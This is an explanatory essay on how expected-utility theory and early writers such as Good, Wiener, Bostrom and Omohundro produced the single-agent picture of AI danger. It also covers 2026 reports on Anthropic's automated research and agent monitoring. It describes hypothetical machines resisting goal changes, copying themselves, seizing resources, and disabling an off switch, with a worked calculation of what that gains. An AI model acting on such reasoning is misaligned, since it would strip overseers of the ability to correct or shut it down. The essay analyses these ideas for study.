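# Rational-agent theory as the source of single-agent framings of AI danger

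## What is the single-agent picture of AI danger?

The single-agent picture is the view that the basic case of AI danger is one powerful optimizer with the wrong goal. An optimizer, in this sense, is any system that steers events toward outcomes that rank high by some measure. The picture took shape around the turn of the century, in design notes, mailing lists and a few philosophy papers, long before anyone had a chatbot to worry about. It still shapes a good deal of research. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, judge that researchers developed most current safety methods with "a single powerful A(G)I entity in mind". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any task people routinely do.)

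Two small organizations did much of the early work. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded one of them, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. He finished his first notes on a self-improving AI in 1998, according to the wiki biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. MIRI's main research agenda was the mathematics of ideal reasoning and choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the other, the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future.

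### Agents, goals and paperclips

An agent is a system that people describe as having goals and choosing actions to reach them. People and chess programs fit this description, and some philosophers extend it to companies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as "the ability to change the world to achieve goals" and treats it as separate from intelligence. The paper proposes building a very capable system that only explains and predicts, with no goals of its own in the world. A powerful AI therefore need not be an agent, and describing one as an agent makes an assumption about it.

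Economists and philosophers represent an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. In expected-utility theory, the agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. The theory's axioms are the conditions under which a set of preferences can be represented by such numbers.

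The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. For this machine, the utility of an outcome is the number of paperclips in it. It therefore prefers a world with a million paperclips and no people to one with a thousand paperclips and eight billion people. The machine has no malice toward people, but they add nothing to the count, and the matter in their bodies and cities could become more paperclips.

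In Bostrom's example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a machine's goal, leaving it with the aim of making paperclips. The machine plans better than any human and can invent technologies that no human has, so it is quite possibly unrivalled, and it converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal", and it would not recognize the mistake and correct it on its own. This is because it evaluates any proposed change by its current goal, and a machine without that goal would make fewer paperclips.

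This is an extreme case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users want. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the makers state the goal badly, and the system follows it as stated. In goal misgeneralization, they state it well, but the system learns a different goal that produces the right behavior during training and the wrong behavior afterwards. Bostrom's programmers misspecify the goal. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip Maximizer")* credits Yudkowsky with the first mention of the idea. He has since said that he had in mind something closer to misgeneralization, in which the makers aim at one goal and the machine's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to a human. An engineer would treat the two faults differently, but in both cases the disaster follows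 from one machine having the wrong utility function.

### Three claims in one picture

The paperclip story contains three claims. The first is that the unit of analysis is a single agent. A unit of analysis is the thing a theory takes as its basic object, such as a machine, a firm or a society. The second claim is that a wrong goal causes the harm, and the third is that the harm consists of people losing control to that agent.

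Research on AI commonly treats a single agent as the unit of analysis, even when the subject isn't danger. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) calls the rational-agent framework "pervasive" in the study of artificial intelligence. The framework typically assumes a clearly bounded entity that receives observations from an environment and acts on it. Everyone and everything else, including the machine's owner, belongs to the environment. The survey also notes that this boundary is difficult to apply to software, because people can copy it, and many copies working in parallel do not look much like a single agent interacting with its environment.

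In 2003, Bostrom observed that a second copy of an artificial mind would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware, so such minds could soon "exist in great numbers". He added that efficiency might still favor putting all the computing power into a single super-intellect. His definition counts a network of computers as one intellect but excludes corporations and the scientific community, the best-known examples of collective intelligence, because he considered them not integrated enough. He pointed out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

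Loss of control is a stronger claim than harm, because a hospital can still switch off a faulty medical program that kills patients. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be able to "thwart any attempt to prevent the implementation of its top goal", and Bengio and colleagues write of a loss of control that humans could not reverse. The takeover need not be fast, though many versions of the story say it is, and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, treats abruptness as the defining feature of what she calls the decisive view of AI catastrophe. A single machine could take over slowly. The LessWrong article also allows for a paperclip disaster without runaway growth in intelligence, in which a fairly ordinary system uses a narrow trick to seize control of a society that has already automated itself.

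The three claims fit together neatly in the paperclip case, which makes it tempting to suppose that they must. They need not.

Suppose ten AI systems each run a factory on the same river, each for a different owner. The owners all want clean water, but they all forgot to include it in the goal, so every system maximizes output and dumps its waste into the river. All ten systems are misaligned, but none has taken control of anything, and switching one off leaves nine-tenths of the waste in the water. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, companies that pollute while optimizing profits, as a milder example of what the paperclip maximizer does.

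A single powerful system could also be dangerous while doing exactly what its owner wants. Bostrom warned that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only "its own creators or those who commissioned it", which would leave everyone else at the mercy of the owners who control it. He counts this as a failure to give the machine the right goal because his standard is the good of humanity at large, though the machine would have no fault if judged by what its makers want. Whether the goal is "wrong" depends on whose wishes set the standard, and the word "misalignment" tends to hide that.

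Finally, imagine a thousand people who let AI assistants look after their savings. A rumor spreads that their bank is in trouble. Each assistant immediately withdraws its client's money, as the client would wish, since anyone who waits may find nothing left. The bank is sound, but no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so it fails. Clients whose assistants are slower lose their savings. No assistant has a bad goal, and none gains control of anything. Making one assistant more patient would only move its client to the back of the queue. A government guarantee on deposits would help, because it would remove the reason to rush to withdraw.

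Describing the bank run requires a multi-agent model, in which the outcome depends on the choices of several agents that respond to each other. The bank run is also a small example of institutional dynamics, which are changes driven by how firms, states, markets and rules interact. These changes may happen without any participant intending them. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems. It argues that capable agents act inside larger systems full of incentives and unequal information, so safety depends on the design of those systems as well as on the agent.

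Writers on AI more often compare the danger to a race than to a bank run. *Alignment is not all you need* warns that competition may push even careful developers to release systems that are not ready. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) goes further and drops the assumption that the AI is a maximizer. It argues that language models learn largely by imitating human text and do not seem to maximize anything, although newer training methods that reward correct answers may bring back some of the old worry. It still warns of danger, because competition over scarce resources can drive even reasonable parties to violence, as human history shows. Kasirzadeh describes a slower route, in which many smaller disruptions to markets, elections and public trust weaken a society until a modest shock brings it down.

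These other cases were known but got less attention. When Everitt and colleagues compared the field's published research agendas in 2018, they found only one, from the Future of Life Institute, broad enough to cover the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI. They added that many of the other organizations evidently cared about these consequences too.

### Two explanations for the picture

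One explanation for this pattern is that the theory of rational agents led early writers to the single-agent picture. Philosophers of science would call this explanation internalist, because it appeals to a field's own ideas. On this account, the writers reasoned roughly that an agent makes choices in an environment, which includes other people, firms and governments as things to predict and work around. They defined intelligence as skill at reaching outcomes with high utility. A sufficiently intelligent agent would therefore have good beliefs and excellent plans, so any serious fault would have to be in its utility function, and danger would mean a powerful agent with the wrong one.

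The theory reached the field in several pieces. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines might design better machines, which might then design even better ones. Expected-utility theory came from economics. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes reward in any computable environment, and Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure an agent's "optimization power", its ability to hit improbable targets. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, was a specialty at MIRI. The claim that these ideas led people to the single-agent picture could mean that at least one of them required it, and the evidence for that would have to come from the definitions and theorems. It could also mean only that they made a single agent the easiest thing to write down, which we would judge by what people chose to study where the theory left them free.

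The rival, externalist explanation points to the founders' social position. The researcher Kate Crawford gave a well-known version in a 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, which opens with the warnings of Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was an artificial "apex predator". People who already faced discrimination, she argued, had more immediate dangers, such as biased software in courts and hiring. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument about technology billionaires. He thinks they expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because they run their own businesses that way.

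Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied to Chiang that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes from this that there will never be fusion power. This works as a reply to anyone who infers that superintelligent AI is imaginary because it resembles companies. It doesn't address the historical question of why the belief in such AI became popular, since even a true belief can owe its popularity to the kind of people who first held it.

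*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) offers a more measured version, arguing that associating intelligence with the professional class misdirects concerns about AI, and that equating intelligence with dominance feeds the fear of superintelligence. The forum post *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* offers another from inside the field. It attributes the community's focus on like-minded elites partly to a "founder effect", the lasting influence of a group's first members, and partly to the field's youth and the abstractness of the risks.

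Kasirzadeh combines the two explanations in a footnote about why research on existential risk and research on AI ethics grew apart. She suggests two possible reasons. One is that existential risk research had long centered on models of an agent and its environment. The other is that its leading voices, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, often held worldviews that many people in AI ethics found troubling or irrelevant, such as effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning.

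Most of the social critics were asking a slightly different question. Crawford asked why superintelligence got more attention than biased software, and Chiang asked why people imagine it as ruthless. Neither complaint is about the number of agents. A wealthy man in California could worry just as easily about a cartel of machines or a market crash as about a single powerful machine. If the founders' social position explains the single-agent picture, something further must connect that position to imagining one machine instead of many.

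## Did the intelligence explosion argument of 1965 need only one machine?

The original argument is one paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The version below includes the steps Good left unstated.

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses "any man however clever" at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
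3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
5. People put this ability to use in every round, or the machines do so themselves.
6. Machine intelligence therefore grows in an "intelligence explosion" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good stated the definition, the remark about design and the conclusion, but he did not spell out the repetition or say who keeps the process going. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

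In logic, "a machine" means at least one. If the argument is sound, one ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. It doesn't follow that there would be only one, or that one would end up in charge.

### A population of machines, or a firm

Almost all of the argument still holds if a population of machines replaces the single one. Design is still an intellectual activity, and a population of good designers can produce better designers, which can then do the same.

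Good's argument requires that the machine can design something better than itself, which doesn't obviously follow from its being better at design than any person. The philosopher David Chalmers, who restated the argument in 2010, filled this gap by pointing out that people designed the first machine. If that machine designs better than people do, it can design a machine better than the best one people can design, and therefore better than itself.

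Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but large groups of people build such machines. Suppose five thousand engineers work for four years to build a machine that works a hundred times as fast as any of them. One such machine would need 200 years to repeat their 20,000 years of labor. A thousand copies would need about ten weeks if the work divided neatly among them. A lone machine may therefore be ultraintelligent by Good's definition and still improve itself very slowly.

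A firm that uses machines is a harder case. A chipmaker already designs chips better than any individual, and it uses computers to design the next ones, so on a loose reading the explosion should have started decades ago. Computers did improve quickly, but better chips did not make the engineers any better. If human work takes up a tenth of the time needed to design a chip, infinitely fast computers would make the firm only ten times as fast. This cycle can become an explosion only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking. The firm's owners must also agree to pay for every round, and they will consider what their rivals are doing.

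Good's argument thus hardly depends on there being only one machine, but it depends heavily on the designers being machines, because their designs have to improve the designers themselves.

### Good's question of control

The number of machines matters more for control. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If there were many machines, a docile one might also help people control the others, but a single machine that resisted control could do damage even if the rest were docile.

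James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paragraph almost always leave out this condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat attributes this claim to Good's belief that war, pollution and the nuclear arms race required better thinking than humans could manage. Good was mainly hopeful about the machine, provided it could be controlled.

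I. J. Good didn't explain what would make a machine disobey. His word "docile" describes a machine that does what people ask, but it doesn't specify what a disobedient machine would want or how its makers might accidentally give it the wrong aim.

Good had come closer to the subject of goals six years earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He did not explain there how an attempt to give machines that aim could fail.

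The word "them" also shows that Good did not always think of one machine. Neither did Alan Turing, his wartime colleague. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Turing considered keeping "the machines in a subservient position" by cutting their power at strategic moments. Even in 1965, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he warned that they would create social problems. He used the singular mostly for the first one.

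### Wiener's wrong goals

Norbert Wiener had already published a fuller account of wrong goals in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He began with existing checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. The programmers no longer fully controlled them, and Wiener expected the same of machines used for more serious work.

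His gravest example is a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a missile war. The machine can't learn from real missile wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so it has to learn from war games. A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. If that rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may secure "a nominal victory on points" even though the country does not survive. For example, if a rule awards ten points for each enemy city destroyed and subtracts five for each city lost, a war in which both countries lose all fifty of their cities counts as a win by 250 points.

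In Wiener's second, more mundane example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsalable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He expected disastrous results wherever people couple "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" in a common purpose and communicate that purpose incompletely. Fast machines make this worse because they may finish before people learn that anything is wrong.

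None of this requires a superhuman machine. The bottle factory is stupid, and the market limits the damage, because nobody delivers more glass to an owner who can't pay for it. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is roughly a bottle factory with enough intelligence to overcome everybody who would stop it, and Good's explosion offers a way for a machine to become that intelligent. Most of the single-agent picture comes from combining Wiener's misstated purpose with Good's runaway growth.

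Still, a misstated purpose is a problem for organizations as well as machines. If a health ministry pays hospitals for each operation, they may perform many needless ones. Wiener would not have found the comparison strange, since he elsewhere described organizations as a kind of machine.

### Solomonoff's research community

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning from data, added the group of researchers that the 1965 argument left out. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) distinguished a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving ability from one with the capacity of the whole computer science community. He expected it to take about ten years to get from the first to the second, as people built ten thousand duplicates of the original machine.

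His model of what happens next has two equations. In them, *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, *x* is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both *c* and *x* equal 1 at the start.

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The community therefore grows faster when there is more money to spend or when computing is cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community that stayed at its original size would halve the cost of computing every four years, as he judged the real one was doing. Combining the equations gives:

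dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of the community's size, *c* reaches infinity at a definite date. If *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community, this takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought a hundredfold growth in 11 years very likely.

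In this model, the number of machine researchers explodes, but none of them has to become cleverer than a human computer scientist. Chalmers called this kind of process a speed explosion, to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation is more intelligent than the last.

The model also assumes a funder. If *R* is zero, the community stays at its original size and computing keeps getting cheaper only at the old rate, so the explosion requires someone to keep paying for it. The equations do not specify who pays, and they leave out any rival who might be funding an explosion of their own.

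Solomonoff had a reason to prefer one big machine. In an afterthought to the paper, he wrote that two experts who share a head are better than two who share a room. Scientists share ideas through slow speech, whereas the parts of a large machine could exchange everything in full detail, so a machine ten times as large should do much more than ten times as much science. This is a serious argument, and it resembles Bostrom's remark that efficiency might favor a single super-intellect. But the advantage depends on how well separate machines can communicate, and much of it disappears if they can pass their internal states to one another directly.

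### Vinge's networks and Chalmers's ratio

Good's successors did not all picture a computer in a room. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that become superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks together with their users
- very close links between individual people and computers
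- biological improvement of the human brain.

He thought the internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, was progressing fastest and might get there before anything else.

Vinge also described competition, an institutional dynamic, a decade before Bostrom's paperclip example. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else gets it first. In his view, competition would also undermine safety rules built into a machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted machine, and competitors would favor the dangerous kind.

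Even so, Vinge's network becomes dangerous when it "wakes up" as a single entity. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* also describes a superintelligence as one intellect, though its definition leaves open what that intellect is made of, so it could have many parts. Good's argument did not require a single mind, because a network whose users and machines never form one could still design better networks.

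Chalmers identified the premise on which the argument most depends, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, even an endless series of generations adds only about 21%. Good's premises do not rule out the second case. Yudkowsky's 2013 work on the returns from reinvesting intelligence, and his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, concern the same question.

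Even if the proportionality thesis were true, it would not determine how many machines are involved. The system that designs its successor could be one computer, ten thousand copies or an entire laboratory, as long as its ability to design grows with its intelligence. Chalmers also allowed that obstacles might prevent an explosion, for example if the systems were not inclined to build successors or something stopped them. A single machine, a group of copies and a laboratory would face different obstacles, which is a reason to specify which kind of system is meant.

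Good's conclusion leads to the single-agent picture only with the added assumption that the first machine pulls so far ahead that no other matters. Whether it does depends on the type of growth. If two isolated laboratories both follow Solomonoff's equation, with one six months behind the other, the leader is about twice the follower's size six months before reaching its infinity point and about seven times its size one month before. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between them would stay constant.

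Discoveries spread between real laboratories. If the leader and a follower buy chips from the same suppliers, the leader's discoveries make computing cheaper for the follower too. Staff change jobs, and rivals read published papers or steal secret ones. A single "first machine" is harmless shorthand in discussing whether an explosion could begin, but assuming only one machine needs a separate argument when discussing who would control the world afterwards.

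### The loop in 2026

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures for its own version of the loop. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, collaborated with people on more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously.

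The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated the AI's part on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. The share led by Claude was under 1% in February, so it has grown dramatically, though a company's own model is a questionable judge of how much it contributes. The figure also measures work, and a quarter of the work may not produce a quarter of the progress.

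At any one time in August, about 30,000 AI agents, rather than a lone machine redesigning itself, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that such agents pass dozens of separate tasks to their own sub-agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier that year, describes people supplying the goals and Claude increasingly finding the methods.

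The company tried this arrangement on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success by how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed experiments and shared findings with one another, closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Within those limits, a group of machines did the kind of work that Good assigned to a single machine.

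The loop as a whole resembles the firm more than the population. Anthropic reports that as agents wrote more code, human review of it became a bottleneck, as the chipmaker's engineers would. Anthropic calls this Amdahl's law, after the rule in computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

Anthropic is accelerating its AI development anyway. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause, and its best guess was that AI was speeding up the work.

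That estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, and messier work may have sped up less. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An explosion would require more than a doubled pace, since each gain in speed would have to help produce the next. METR considered such an explosion a real possibility and found no shortage of computing power or data holding progress back.

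Good's use of the singular still fits in one respect, because thirty thousand agents running copies of the same model do not have independent characters. If training gives that model a bad habit, every copy may have it, and adding more copies would not provide the safety that a variety of designs might.

Control, however, now depends largely on how companies organize their work. An automated system screens each action Anthropic's agents propose, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. IT之家 reports that a second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, of which people examine only the fifty or so most urgent.

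The speed of the loop also depends on what competitors do. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that a slowdown could let the least cautious ones catch up. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Under this plan, laboratories would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and each would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in Pachocki's main one, which tests how well a model predicts text before the training that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems.

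## How does expected-utility theory turn a wrong goal into a danger?

Good described how machines might become very capable, and Wiener described how people might give a machine the wrong purpose. Neither explained why a capable machine with a wrong purpose would resist correction or take things that people need. In the 2000s, writers on AI danger found an explanation in expected-utility theory. The argument below combines points from several authors.

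1. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money, time or energy for nothing.
2. A very capable agent would avoid such losses.
3. An agent that avoids them acts as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. For almost any utility function, such an agent gets more utility if it stays in operation, keeps its goal and acquires resources.
5. People need those resources too, and may try to switch the agent off. Unless its goal includes their welfare, it has a reason to stop them.

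### Four axioms and a theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed the modern form of the theory in the 1940s, as groundwork for their theory of games. It concerns choices between gambles, where a gamble gives each of several outcomes a probability. Their theorem starts from four axioms, which Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states roughly like this:

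- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. It is never simply unable to compare them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and will keep B when that chance is large enough.
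- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when both gambles otherwise give C. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

According to the theorem, an agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it had a utility function and always chose the gamble with the highest expected utility.

A hiker's preferences can show where the numbers come from. She prefers a day in the mountains to a day at home, and a day at home to a broken leg. We can give the mountains a utility of 1 and the broken leg a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some risk of a broken leg at which she is indifferent between going and staying. If that risk is 5%, a day at home has a utility of 0.95. Independence then lets us put that gamble in place of the day at home wherever it appears. A coin toss between the mountains and home is therefore worth 0.975,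 and she should prefer it to a 97% chance of the mountains with a 3% chance of a broken leg.

The hiker does not need to do any arithmetic, because the theorem only describes a pattern in her choices. It also does not specify what she wants, so the same pattern fits a machine whose goal is to make paperclips.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that a machine would satisfy the axioms concerns circular preferences, which violate transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $10.

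| Swap | Reason for accepting | Item afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | It prefers C to A | C | $9 |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | B | $8 |
| B for A | It prefers A to B | A | $7 |

After three swaps, the agent has the item it started with, is $3 poorer, and is willing to make the same swaps again. Gustafsson (2022) uses losses like this in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that preferences which violate expected-utility theory are irrational. In one of the book's examples, a professor bribes a dean with $20 at a time to swap one job contract for another, and ends up with the first contract again, $60 poorer.

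The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied the argument to machines. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that self-improving systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. In a short version of the argument, given at a conference in 2008 and published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy.

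Omohundro observed that in a market, rivals look for your inconsistencies and use them to take your money, which pushes you to become more rational. Natural selection does something similar to species. But markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for every weakness, including those nobody has found yet, and would remove them where this did not take too many resources. In the limit, it would behave as a rational economic agent.

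Yudkowsky set out his own version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which opens with the question of why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. His writing from 2008 relied more on the idea that minds could differ far more than human experience suggests.

Bostrom (2012) reached the same conclusions about danger without the money pump. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he considered the related argument that an agent with inconsistent beliefs will lose to a clever bookmaker. He replied that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it expects to meet no such bookmakers or has a policy of never betting, and that it might even gain by saving itself the effort of being consistent. His own argument needs an agent that plans well toward a goal some way in the future, a much weaker requirement than the four axioms.

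### Almost any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent can use this skill to count the grains of sand on a beach as readily as to cure disease.

He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also held that a mind can be intelligent without being rational in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This may well be irrational, but the man could still plan superbly for the other six days. Likewise, even if anyone who fully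 grasped morality would have to act on it, a machine might plan very well without grasping it.

The thesis mainly removes the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind. Even critics tend to accept this point. In a debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But the thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it does not establish which ones people are likely to build.

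Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from their training text. He adds that a machine without such values could not identify what is relevant, and would face more possibilities than any computer could evaluate. If he is right about language models, that is reassuring about one kind of machine, but it does not refute Bostrom's claim about possible minds. It is also easy to understand people's values without sharing them, as a good con artist does. Heylighen concludes that no machine could calculate its way to the subgoals that Bostrom feared. This seems hasty, since a machine does not need to evaluate every possibility to infer that it can't finish a job if it is switched off.

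### Much the same subgoals

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some subgoals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goal, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources.

Omohundro's example was a robot that only wants to play chess. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. He warned that it would also break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources, because more resources would let it play more chess. Like the paperclip maximizer, it would protect its goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge, and pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one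 helps with many other goals.

A modest goal does not necessarily make an agent safe. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has already made them. It can't be certain that it counted correctly. Another inspection might raise its confidence only from 99.9% to 99.99%, but nothing else it could do would increase its expected utility. So it keeps inspecting, and acquires more resources to inspect with.

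A simple calculation shows the effect of a wrong goal. Suppose a machine expects to make a million paperclips a year for the next ten years, but there is a 20% chance that its unhappy owners will switch it off tomorrow. If it does nothing, it can expect to make 8 million paperclips. Disabling the switch would take the time needed to make 100,000 paperclips, leaving 9.9 million. Even with a 10% chance that the owners catch it and shut it down immediately, it can expect to make about 8.9 million by disabling the switch, which is still more than by doing nothing.

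A machine with a better goal would calculate in the same way but value different outcomes. If it valued what its owners wanted, their decision to switch it off would be evidence that it was doing harm, so it would have a reason to let them. Under the theory, therefore, capability is dangerous only in combination with a wrong goal.

### People as threats and resources

The paperclip calculation represents the owners as two probabilities, a 20% chance that they switch the machine off and a 10% chance that they catch it. This step treats the owners as part of the machine's surroundings, like the weather, and so removes other agents from the argument.

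The role of other agents changes quickly in Omohundro's talk. Near the beginning, they are adversaries who look for a machine's inconsistencies, and without them a circular preference might do the machine little harm. By the end, they are the ones who get hurt as the machine collects resources. Bostrom noted that people might be threats to a superintelligence and that they "certainly constitute physical resources". In his exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky called leaving people alive an opportunity cost, meaning the paperclips the machine would have to forgo.

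The axioms don't require this. A utility function can give weight to anything, including other people's happiness, and von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted the theory for situations where several players try to outguess one another. A good planner would also expect its owners to respond. If they have heard of machines that tamper with switches, they may watch more closely. If the chance of being caught is 30%, disabling the switch is worth only about 6.9 million paperclips, so the machine leaves it alone. The owners could also install a second switch or offer the machine a bargain.

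A bakery that cares only about profit still buys flour instead of seizing the mill, because the miller can call the police or sell to someone else. The bakery would take the flour only if it were so powerful that nobody could stop it. The argument that a wrong goal leads to the loss of everything therefore depends on an assumption about the agent's power as well as on its utility function.

Bostrom's boldest claim about resources, that they would be worth acquiring without limit, applies to a superintelligent singleton, which he defined as an agent that faces no significant rivals or opposition. Such an agent could send self-copying spacecraft in every direction, and the first one would account for almost the whole cost of colonizing space. An agent with rivals might arrive late and find that others had already taken everything. Bostrom conceded that if a superintelligence is unsure whether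 it has powerful rivals, its reasons for acting become complicated "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

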